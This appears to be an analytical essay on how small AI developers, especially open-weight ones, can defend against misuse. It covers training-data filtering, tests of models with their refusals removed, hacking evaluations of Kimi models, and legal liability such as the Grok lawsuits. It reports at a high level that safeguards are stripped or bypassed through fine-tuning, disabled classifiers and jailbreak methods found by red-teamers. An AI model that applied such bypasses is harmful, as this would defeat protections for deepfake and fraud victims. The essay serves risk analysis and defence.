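An API provider can postpone a defence if it will work on all customers as soon as it is added, and if closing an account stops any harm in the meantime. Text classifiers often meet both conditions at a company with a few hundred customers, if somebody reads a sample of requests each week. Identity documents, round-the-clock staff, a public detection tool and software for linking accounts can usually wait as well, and all of these defences are good candidates for a trigger. The exception is a model with unusually dangerous abilities, because a single successful request may do unacceptable harm.

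Some defences can't be left until later. The provider needs logs, or at least a record of accounts, times and scores, from the first request. It needs a way to tie each account to a person before there are too many accounts to go back through. It also needs to be able to switch off a single feature within minutes, on every route that leads to it.

A provider whose model makes pictures or voices of real people also needs a working output check before it launches that feature, because it can't recall the outputs afterwards. If the check isn't ready, the provider can launch without that feature.

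## Open-weight developers: a release that cannot be withdrawn

An API provider can hold back a risky feature, add it later, and switch it off if people abuse it. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw them. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o had made the model flatter users and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published that model's weights. People download gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

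Waiting for evidence therefore helps an open-weight developer much less. When it learns of abuse, it can fix only its next model, and copies of the old one keep running. If a tenth of the remaining users of the old version switched to the fixed one each month, 28% would still be using the old one after a year. Abusers would switch last, because the fix is meant to stop them.

Other people can fine-tune a published model until it stops refusing requests, and thousands of text models altered this way are already available to download. That leaves the developer with the defences it builds into the weights before release and the choice of whether and when to publish.

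### Three versions of Stable Diffusion

Stability AI, a London start-up, published the image model Stable Diffusion 1.0 in August 2022, four months after OpenAI began offering DALL-E 2 through its own servers. Kamachee and colleagues list Stable Diffusion's defences as a licence, a user agreement, beta testing and a classifier that blocked sexual images. Stability couldn't enforce the licence or the agreement on other people's computers. The beta testing apparently didn't cover sexual deepfakes, and anyone who downloaded the model could switch off the classifier. Stability had trained the model on lightly checked internet images that included a lot of pornography and some child abuse material, so the model could make sexual pictures once the classifier was off.

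At first people mostly made fake nudes of celebrities. In September 2022 new software let them adapt the model to a particular person using a few photographs, so anyone with pictures online could become a target. Other programmers added simple interfaces and ready-made settings. A year later, 34 services that made such images drew more than 24 million visitors in a month, and Stability, which had built none of these tools, could not stop them.

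Stability filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2, released in November 2022. Many users were angry, and the company loosened the filter within weeks. Its next major model, SDXL, came out in July 2023 and seems to have been trained on unfiltered data again. Kamachee and colleagues counted the models on Civitai that users had built on each version and tagged as sexual.

| Version | Sexual material in the training data | Models on Civitai tagged as sexual |
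|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Weakly filtered | 37,075 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Filtered | 186 |
| SDXL | Apparently unfiltered | 19,015 |

Users built about 200 sexual models on version 1 for each one they built on version 2. The same company made all three within a year, which rules out some of the explanations that complicate comparisons between companies. But Kamachee and colleagues use sexual content in general as a proxy for sexual images of people who never consented, and many of these models may not show real people. Users also disliked version 2 for reasons unrelated to nudity, such as its no longer imitating well-known artists. To separate the effect of the filter from the effect of unpopularity, we would need to know how many non-sexual models people built on each version.

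Even if the filter explains most of the gap, it probably prevented little harm, because anyone who disliked version 2 could keep using version 1. The late filter also lost Stability goodwill. If Stability had filtered version 1, people who wanted sexual images would have had to wait for another company to publish a model as good. That might have taken only months, but fewer people would have been building tools for making deepfakes in the meantime.

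Filtering did drive users away, but the company had just given them an unfiltered model for free. A developer that filters its first release has no earlier unfiltered version to compete with, so a founder could be wrong to expect the same backlash.

### Ten video models

Video models are now being misused as image models were in 2022. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces child abuse material, found 13 realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Some of the increase may reflect better detection.

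Kamachee and colleagues studied which models people use to make sexual videos in general. They selected all ten general-purpose families of video models on Hugging Face that dated from 2024 or later and had more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025. They then searched for each family's name in three ordinary and three sexual Reddit forums, on Civitai, and on a site that archives Civitai's models. The percentages below are each family's share of the combined search results for all ten.

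| Model family | Ordinary Reddit forums | Sexual Reddit forums | Ordinary models on Civitai and the archive | Sexual models on Civitai and the archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 15.8% | 40.1% | 41.2% | 62.0% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24.0% | 45.5% | 8.8% | 7.8% |
| HunyuanVideo | 8.7% | 6.0% | 23.7% | 15.9% |
| LTX-Video | 10.9% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5.9% |
| Mochi 1 | 4.4% | 0.2% | 13.6% | 0.7% |
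| Cosmos | 6.0% | 0.1% | 3.7% | 3.0% |

Alibaba's Wan and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion account for 86% of the results in the sexual forums and 40% in the ordinary ones. Mochi 1, from the small start-up Genmo, is fairly popular on Civitai for ordinary models but almost absent among sexual ones. A small company can evidently publish a video model that people like without it becoming a standard tool for pornography.

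The figures are rough because a search result may be a post that only mentions a model, and the results for LTX-Video differ between the two kinds of site. Among finished videos on Civitai, Wan made up 94% of the sexual ones and 91% of the rest, so part of its lead reflects its overall popularity.

The safeguards developers report don't predict these results well. Alibaba's technical report on Wan lists a check for sexual content among its data filters, yet people use Wan for sexual videos more than almost any other model. Nvidia released Cosmos with separate programs that screen prompts and finished videos, but anyone running a copy can leave them out. Even so, Cosmos is rare in the sexual forums, probably because Nvidia designed it for training robots and cars. A developer that has filtered its data still needs to check what the finished model can do.

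### Keeping knowledge out of a model

Developers filter training data in stages because checking all of it carefully would take too much computation. They first remove websites known for harmful material. A quick check, such as a search for listed technical terms, then flags suspicious documents among the rest, and a slower classifier checks only those. The developers train the model on whatever is left.

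In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering training data makes harmful knowledge harder to add later. They trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters, a size that a small company can afford, with and without documents related to biological weapons. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Their resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of models protected only by safety training after the initial training, and they performed no worse in other subjects. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

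The filter also removed many harmless documents, and it didn't stop the models from using dangerous information that somebody gave them. It therefore protects less when a model can search the web, as most new ones can.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, whose contributors include O'Brien, concludes that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and less well against niche scientific topics or simple tendencies such as rudeness. OpenAI tried filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Nobody knows yet how well filtering can limit hacking, because attacking software takes much the same knowledge as writing and protecting it.

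Timing is the main difficulty for a small company. Developers often discover that a filter has failed only at the end of a long training run, and they may have to start again. A company that builds on somebody else's weights can't filter the original training data, but it can choose a base model whose developer did, and it can filter any data it adds.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to protect a model that has already learned something dangerous. In one version, the developer simulates short bursts of harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that each burst has less effect. A related method, unlearning, is meant to erase the knowledge itself, which is hard once a model has absorbed it. Neither method guarantees protection, because an attacker with enough data and further training can undo any safeguard. The developer can only make the attack slower and more expensive,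 which may be enough to stop a teenager with a laptop but would barely hinder a state.

### Testing the model that abusers will have

A developer that tests only the model it publishes learns little about the modified versions abusers will use. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI modified the model as an attacker might. Its researchers removed the model's refusals and found that this did not reduce its abilities. They also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and gave it tools such as a web browser.

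The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. It was slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but OpenAI judged that it did not substantially advance what such models could do. OpenAI also considered whether the model could help improve AI systems, but it was far from dangerous in that area, and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

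OpenAI was judging its own product by its own threshold, but it tested for the right thing. The result can still go out of date, because other people's tools improve even though the weights stay the same. A test of Stable Diffusion for deepfakes of private individuals in August 2022 would have missed the software that appeared in September.

A small developer can't repeat OpenAI's programme, but it can give one engineer a week and a rented server to try to misuse the model with popular free tools. For an image company, that would probably be a better use of a week than writing a licence.

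Testing the published models is still useful, since many people never change what they download. In 2026 the results varied widely between companies, and some small developers ranked among the safest in Tech Against Terrorism's test of 27 models on terrorist prompts. A company doesn't need a large staff to train a model to refuse, because the work ends before release and nobody has to be on call afterwards.

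Z.ai's GLM-5.2, by contrast, refused none of SaferAI's hacking and biology tasks, although it was only a few months behind the leading closed models in ability. One of those models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. The Next Web quotes SaferAI's Henry Papadatos: "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. It released GLM-5.3 more cautiously, which suggests that it may have learned from the criticism.

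Users can also bypass the safeguards on closed models. The safety group FAR.AI found hundreds of ways to make xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro comply with almost any request they would otherwise refuse. But xAI and Google can block those methods for every user.

### Kimi K3, tested before its weights came out

Moonshot began serving Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. In between, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test AI models, measured the model's hacking ability and published a preliminary assessment on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

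One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that Google's Chrome browser uses to run web pages' code, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The other simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Far higher |
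| Flaws used to take full control | Not reported | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 on average |
| Attempts that completed the whole attack | Not reported | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the two best |

K3 was well behind the leaders, but it was stronger than any open-weight model that UK AISI / CAISI knew of in June. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write attacks or break into the network. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Therefore, for an ordinary criminal, the difference between K3 and its rivals was smaller than the table suggests, and K3 may have been more useful.

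The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. K3's one complete attack shows that it could break into a small, badly protected company if somebody gave it a way in.

Moonshot published the weights anyway, along with some of the software for running the model at scale, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports. Outsiders had tested the model during the delay, as staged release is meant to allow. But Moonshot had four days left to respond and had already announced the release date.

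### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing hacking data

Moonshot acted before release with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It introduced the model in late October 2026 and made it available immediately through its apps and API. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November. They were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

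K3.1 Pro is K3 with a great deal of extra training. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during this training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the improvement to security material in the general data for the middle stage of training, and to security exercises among the tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

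It then compared the result with a version trained without the removals. The company's own unpublished test uses recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the filtered model succeeded on 81.0% of the tasks and the unfiltered one on 90.5%. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that K3 scored 33.3% on the same test and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7%.

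These four percentages match scores of 17, 19, 7 and 18 tasks out of 21, and no smaller test could produce all of them. If there were 21 tasks, the filter made a difference of two tasks, which could easily be luck. A test with 42 or 63 tasks would also fit the percentages and would make the result somewhat firmer.

Even if the results are taken at face value, the filter had little effect. Without it, the model would have gained 57 points over K3, and the filter reduced that gain by fewer than 10 points. Maier points out that 81% is a high score for a model that anyone will be able to download, but praises Moonshot for publishing the comparison at all.

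A likely reason is that Moonshot began filtering late. K3.1 Pro started from K3, which had already been through the first and longest stage of training, when models pick up most of their knowledge. The filter could limit new practice but couldn't remove what K3 had learned. Hacking also overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to improve. *Deep Ignorance* had neither problem, since its models were trained from scratch and biological weapons are easier to separate from the rest of biology.

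AISI's outside evaluation, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found in December that K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks. It was the first open-weight model to get that far. Neither model completed the hardest network. Mythos 5 was not Anthropic's strongest model by December, but it had represented the best closed models in June. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that K3.1 Pro's refusals could be bypassed in every area of harm they tested.

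Both reports appeared after Moonshot had released the weights. The release came less than two weeks after launch, which was enough time for Moonshot to find faults in its service and read a sample of requests. It was too little for most victims to notice anything, and far too little for a bank or the police to trace a fraud back to the model. People using the hosted version also faced whatever protection Moonshot had on its servers, so their behaviour was a poor guide to what others would do with an unguarded copy.

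A delay would be more useful if the company made the release date depend on the test results. Moonshot could have promised to release the weights two weeks after an outside group reported, provided the model scored below a stated limit. If no government institute has time to test a small developer's model, the developer could ask a university team or a security firm. By waiting, it would lose some publicity and perhaps a few weeks' lead on a rival.

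### A limit that moves

Moonshot says it aims to avoid publishing weights that advance the state of the art in hacking. Maier reports the company's claim that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. AISI's comparison is consistent with this, since K3.1 Pro launched about four months after Mythos 5.

This is an unusually clear rule for an open-weight developer, and outsiders can roughly check it. But it only fixes how far the developer stays behind the leaders, without limiting how dangerous its models can become. If closed models improve quickly, an open developer can follow the rule and still publish a far more harmful model every six months. In December AISI described much the same pattern, with the gap broadly holding while the hacking ability of openly available models rose.

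The rule also makes the wrong comparison, because a closed model with the same ability comes with monitoring, refusals and bans. The marginal risk of Moonshot's model depends more on what other open-weight models can do. By that standard, Moonshot has a better defence than the one it chose, since DeepSeek's model had scored higher on Moonshot's own test. But the results on AISI's networks suggest the opposite, and settling the question would require testing both models on the same networks.

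The gap between open and closed models is also useful to a developer. In July, AISI compared the two on narrow hacking skills and long simulated attacks. Import AI (2026) reports that on 70 narrow tests, GLM-5.2's results were closest to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. Overall, the best open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer for the long attacks.

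An open-weight developer can't see how people use the copies they download, but companies that run models on their own servers and keep logs have usually been offering a model of similar ability for several months. Their misuse reports are therefore the closest thing the developer has to a forecast. If OpenAI or Anthropic catches criminals using a model for a new kind of attack in March, a developer planning to publish a similar model in August knows to test for that attack. The reports are less useful for forecasting misuse of image and voice models, because open models have sometimes been the first of these that people could abuse freely.

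### Why publish at all

Many researchers and companies think the benefits of open weights outweigh these dangers. Customers can adapt a published model to a specialised job and run it on their own machines, so a hospital need not send its records to anyone else. Safety researchers can examine the model in ways that an API doesn't allow, as several groups did after DeepSeek published its R1 model in 2025. Open weights also keep three or four companies from controlling a powerful technology.

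In a recent example from security, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself. The model's lack of refusals may have helped, because someone investigating an attack has to ask what hostile code does, and a model that refused almost every question in SaferAI's hacking test might refuse that one too. Moonshot makes a similar argument about organisations with old software that nobody has checked for years.

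Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions. Papadatos thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both may be right about different victims. Hugging Face has skilled engineers who could use GLM-5.2 during a break-in, whereas a typical clinic would learn about the attack when its screens locked.

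*Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, from the newsletter Interconnects, argues that an attacker needs more than a model's weights. They also need software that gives the model effective tools and enough computing power to run it. Computing power is a real obstacle for the largest models. Even compressed to half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill about 15 graphics processors with 96 gigabytes of memory each, so most people who want to misuse such a model will have to go through a host.

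This argument is least reassuring when applied to small developers. Few of them can afford to train a model with trillions of parameters. They publish models that fit on one good graphics card, and a voice or image model of that size is enough for most of the harm that abusers want to do. Stable Diffusion, an image model, ran on home computers from the first week of its release.

A developer in this position can treat its models differently. It can publish a general language model well below the frontier after modest testing, and keep tools such as a voice cloner or a photo editor on its own servers so that it can still withdraw them.

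## Who pays for misuse, and what the law requires

A company that keeps its voice cloner on its own servers can withdraw it at any time, but it has little reason to hurry while other people bear the losses from its misuse. The case histories suggest that companies respond quickly to their own losses and slowly to other people's.

| Case | Who suffered | What the company stood to lose | How fast it responded once warned |
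|---|---|---|---|
| PayPal, card fraud | Mostly PayPal | The money itself | Put every engineer on the problem |
| Airbnb, ransacked homes | Hosts | The hosts, during a funding round | Within weeks |
| Airbnb, checks on users and listings | Guests and neighbours | Payouts of about 1% of revenue | After years |
| Facebook in Myanmar | Muslims, above all the Rohingya | Very little | More than four years to reach 60 reviewers |

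The two Airbnb rows are the best evidence because they compare a company with itself. Facebook had other reasons to be slow, such as having almost nobody who could read Burmese. But it would probably have hired some Burmese speakers if the posts had been costing it money.

ElevenLabs restricted voice cloning nine days after launch, even though the fake recordings took no money from it and the people imitated, including Emma Watson and Joe Biden, were not its customers. The abuse was public and the press named the company. Bad publicity can evidently push a company to act as charge-backs do, but only when people notice the abuse and can trace it to a product. The press doesn't report which model wrote an ordinary phishing email.

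Grok complicates the claim further. It had far worse publicity than ElevenLabs, and xAI announced its first restriction almost as fast, ten days after launch. But that restriction covered only Grok's public replies on X. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports the Virginia attorney general's explanation that executives removed standard safeguards to bring tens of millions of new users to a lagging product. If so, the abuse was good for business. The company denies this. In a statement quoted in Silverman's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (2026), it blames users who worked to get around its safeguards and says it "acted promptly" to tighten them.

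How quickly a company responds to misuse depends on whether the misuse soon hurts the company, through refunds, lost customers or bad press, and on whether the misuse also brings in users. A few well-known cases can't prove this, but they give founders reason to ask who would bear the harm from each kind of misuse.

### Victims who are not customers

Misuse of an AI product usually harms someone other than its developer or the person misusing it. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes four people who are suing over sexualised images made with Grok. Three of them use X and reported the images there. The fourth, who is not alleged to be an X user, learned in February 2026 that the police had arrested her father, who she says used Grok to alter childhood pictures of her. She had no subscription to cancel, and he never posted the images on X.

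A developer that waits for misuse to show up in its own accounts, as refunds or cancellations, may therefore never see the cost. The fraud victim and the victim's bank share the loss, while the fraudster keeps paying the developer's monthly fee.

Lawsuits are meant to make companies pay for the harm they cause, but they work badly against a company with little money. Suppose a start-up with $2 million runs a 1% risk of causing $100 million of harm, and a defence costing $200,000 would remove that risk. On average, the defence saves the victims $1 million. The company can lose only what it has, so the defence saves it an average of $20,000, a tenth of what the defence costs. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. For severe harms, a founder who considers only the company's money will wait to build defences, even if the courts work perfectly.

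### Whether Section 230 covers what a model writes

Section 230, which shields American websites from liability for what their users post, gave many founders the confidence to deal with abuse as it arose. According to Cistulli's *Generative AI Meets Section 230*, it is unsettled whether the law protects a company whose own model produces the harmful material. Courts have long held that a service loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

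Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator, sued xAI in January 2026 over fake images of her. She argues that whatever Grok generates is "xAI's own creation", The Verge reports. The counter-argument is that the user supplied the photograph and the instruction, and the model only carried it out. That is plausible if the request spells out every detail, but much weaker if the software adds details of its own.

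A federal judge struck down a California law that made platforms remove election deepfakes, partly because X only hosted videos its users had posted (Washington Examiner, *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*). But in *Bouck v. Meta*, a court let a case go ahead over false advertisements made with Meta's generative tools. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter think this ruling could make it easier to sue companies that give advertisers such tools, though the court only assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true.

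Plaintiffs also try to avoid Section 230 by challenging a product's design instead of its content. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted this approach in 2021 when it allowed a suit to proceed over Snapchat's speed filter, which displayed how fast a user was travelling.

A developer may now pay more to defend a lawsuit even if it would eventually win. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that a company can't immediately appeal a lower court's refusal to grant it Section 230 protection and must defend the case first. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that this exposes services of every size to long and costly lawsuits. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that the law's main value was early dismissal. A start-up may have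 to settle a weak claim that a large company could afford to litigate for two years.

### The cases over Grok

By late 2026 Grok's maker, which had been renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, faced lawsuits of several kinds.

| Who is suing | Main argument | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ashley St. Clair | The product is unreasonably dangerous as designed | Moved to federal court. xAI sued her in Texas |
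| Four people in San José | Grok made sexualised images of them without consent | Judge refused in September to pause the case or move it to Texas |
| Three Tennessee teenagers and two later plaintiffs | The company's model made child abuse images from their photographs | Widened in July to include Stability AI |
| Jess Asato, a British member of parliament | Misuse of private information and breach of data protection law | Company filed its defence in October |
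| Oregon and Virginia | The company misled consumers about safety | Filed on 23 November |

Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports the San José ruling. xAI had argued that the three X users accepted terms of service that send disputes to Texas. People who never opened an account haven't accepted any terms, so a developer's usual contract offers little protection against claims from the people its product is most likely to hurt.

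In the Asato case, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), the company says that it did not determine what users typed, and that sensible viewers would recognise the images it left online as fictitious. Asato replies that the company rewrote users' requests to add graphic details and published the results from its own account. A small API provider that passes requests to the model unchanged would have a better case on that point, but a worse one if its system prompt, the standing instruction a developer gives a model, encouraged sexual content.

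Oregon and Virginia rely on ordinary consumer protection law, which has no exemption for small AI companies. Oregon alleges that the companies misrepresented Grok's safety features and failed to disclose known risks. *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. Virginia must prove the number of violations at trial, and 68 would cost more than the invented 20-person company's first-year budget of $168,000. It is unclear whether a court would count images, misled customers or something else. In the meantime, a small developer should not describe a safeguard on its website unless the safeguard works on every route to the model.

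The suit that now includes Stability AI matters most to open-weight developers. The plaintiffs allege that Stability released its first image model knowing that the training data contained child abuse material, and loosened the stricter filter in version 2 because users complained, according to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*. If they succeed, Stability will have to pay in 2026 or later for a model it released in 2022, copies of which it can't recall. The alleged reason for loosening the filter also fits the incentive argument, since Stability would have been responding to its market, which didn't include the children in the pictures.

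In the same complaint, the plaintiffs allege that xAI failed to answer when police asked for the images that one plaintiff's stepfather had generated and for his internet address. xAI holds that users should be pursued. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly making child abuse material with Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). A developer that takes this view needs records good enough to find the user and someone to answer the police.

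### Removal duties and bans on tools

The US Take It Down Act gives victims a faster remedy than a lawsuit. Since May 2026, websites and apps that host users' content have had to remove an intimate image, including a deepfake, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. They must also remove copies. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains how to report a site that misses the deadline. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in the first days of the requirement.

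The duty to remove a deepfake falls on the site where it appears, whether that is X or a small company with a public gallery of its customers' pictures. It doesn't cover an API provider that returns a picture to the customer without publishing it, or a developer that only releases weights. The Act also works only after the harm, because the victim has to find the image before asking for its removal.

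Minnesota went further and banned "nudification" technology itself, so suppliers have a duty before anyone complains. xAI sued to stop the law. In September a federal judge refused to block it, finding that the balance of interests weighed heavily in the state's favour, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. Techdirt, which has no sympathy for such apps, considers the law unconstitutionally broad, and the judge's refusal does not settle that question. Meanwhile, a small image company with customers in Minnesota has to decide whether the law covers its photo editor.

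### Where size or openness takes a developer out of scope

Most rules written specifically for AI developers leave out small companies, open-weight models or both.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Small developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | Developers of general-purpose models offered in the EU | Covered, with less paperwork for open weights |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Models presumed risky above 10²⁵ training operations | Mostly outside |
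| California's SB 53, full duties | Training above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million a year | Outside |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same two limits | Outside |
| US voluntary review | Reportedly closed models only | Outside if they publish weights |
| White House accord | The six large companies that signed it | Outside |

Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-weight developers can skip the first two unless their model poses systemic risk, in which case they must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine model developers since August 2026. The Act calls for simpler ways for small companies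 to comply, but the maximum fine for a model developer is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of €5 million could therefore be fined up to three times that amount.

The EU's computing limit for systemic risk misses the models behind most deepfakes. Training the first Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 GPU hours. Even if every GPU had run at full speed, the training would have used less than a fiftieth of the computation set as the limit.

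California's revenue limit leaves out companies with very large audiences. MiniMax has served hundreds of millions of people, but at the pace of its first six months, its 2026 revenue would be less than half the limit. A company that passes the computing limit but not the revenue limit must still publish a short report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. The full duties include publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Fraud and sexual deepfakes normally fall well below those levels, so removing the revenue limit would add few duties for a small developer of voice or image models.

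The exemption matters more for hacking. A company's revenue is a poor guide to what its model can do. Moonshot had about 300 people at the start of the year, and its model matched Anthropic's June model on simulated networks.

The US government has disclosed little about the voluntary review. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that it apparently leaves out open-weight models, in part because Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association, fearing restrictions on Chinese open models, campaigned for open models. MacCarthy agrees that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt them from testing.

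Reviewers can test an open model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and judge the release by the result. This is a better reply than MacCarthy's to the usual objection that testing an open model's refusals is pointless when anybody can strip them out. MacCarthy replies that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too, for example by training a copy on their answers. That reply is weak because a closed provider can notice somebody collecting millions of answers and stop it.

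The White House accord of September 2026 is narrower still. Only six large companies signed it, and its commitments are voluntary.

Chinese developers also face rules at home. Özcan and colleagues note that China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. A model that complies with them may therefore still be very good at hacking.

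### Pressure from other companies

A small developer that these laws don't cover still depends on companies that can cut it off without going to court. Payment companies have the most direct power over it, because a start-up that can't take cards has almost no revenue. Demands from payment companies contributed to Civitai's ban on models of real people.

This pressure is uneven. Payment companies spent years cutting off websites accused of carrying child sexual abuse material, but a news item collected in Feedbagel's *Lawsuit Against Musk's SpaceXAI and Stability AI Expanded with New Plaintiffs* reports that enforcement weakened after Grok produced such material. In January 2026 three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but the apps stayed. A small image app with the same record would be much easier to drop, so private pressure probably falls hardest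 on the small companies that statutes exempt.

Payment companies and app stores also care more about some harms than others. Sexual images embarrass them, but a subscription used to write scam letters looks to them like any other sale.

Cloud hosts can switch off a developer's servers or refuse to run its model. MacCarthy wants governments to use this control, since anyone running a large open model has to download it from a site and usually has to rent computers to run it. That would do little about a voice model that is small enough to run on a laptop and is already on thousands of them.

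Insurers could make developers pay for their risks in advance by charging more to those that keep no logs, but some are withdrawing cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover. A developer whose policy contains this exclusion bears the whole loss, and victims can recover only what the developer owns.

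Business customers push for misuse defences, but also for terms that weaken them. A bank buying a voice service may ask how the provider stops voice cloning, because it doesn't want its own supplier implicated in fraud against its customers. The same bank may insist that the provider keep no records, which makes scammers harder to find, so the two should agree before signing the contract on which records the provider may keep.

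### Whether rules for large firms entrench them

The main objection to legal duties is that only large companies can afford them. Cistulli argues that narrowing Section 230 would expose start-ups to lawsuits and compliance costs that incumbents could absorb, and so reduce competition. She quotes the Ninth Circuit's warning that websites without protection would face "death by ten thousand duck-bites". Fear of a legal duty can also do damage before the duty applies, as when volunteers closed their forums before the UK's Online Safety Act took effect.

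Cistulli proposes scaling obligations to a company's capacity and the risk of its system, rather than exempting start-ups, and letting start-ups experiment under supervision. This answers much of the objection, but regulators would still have to judge what a company can afford. An investor-funded firm with forty employees and $100 million in the bank can look small or large depending on whether they count staff or cash.

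Fully exempting small companies would leave the people they harm to bear the losses. A deepfake from a company with five employees does as much damage as one from Google, and customers Google refuses would go to the exempt company. Lawmakers could exempt small firms from published frameworks and annual audits, which cost about the same for a company of any size, and still require a working complaint address, basic records and an output check on any product that imitates real people. Basing the exemption on active users would also suit these harms better than basing it on revenue, because a company can reach millions of people long before it earns $500 million.
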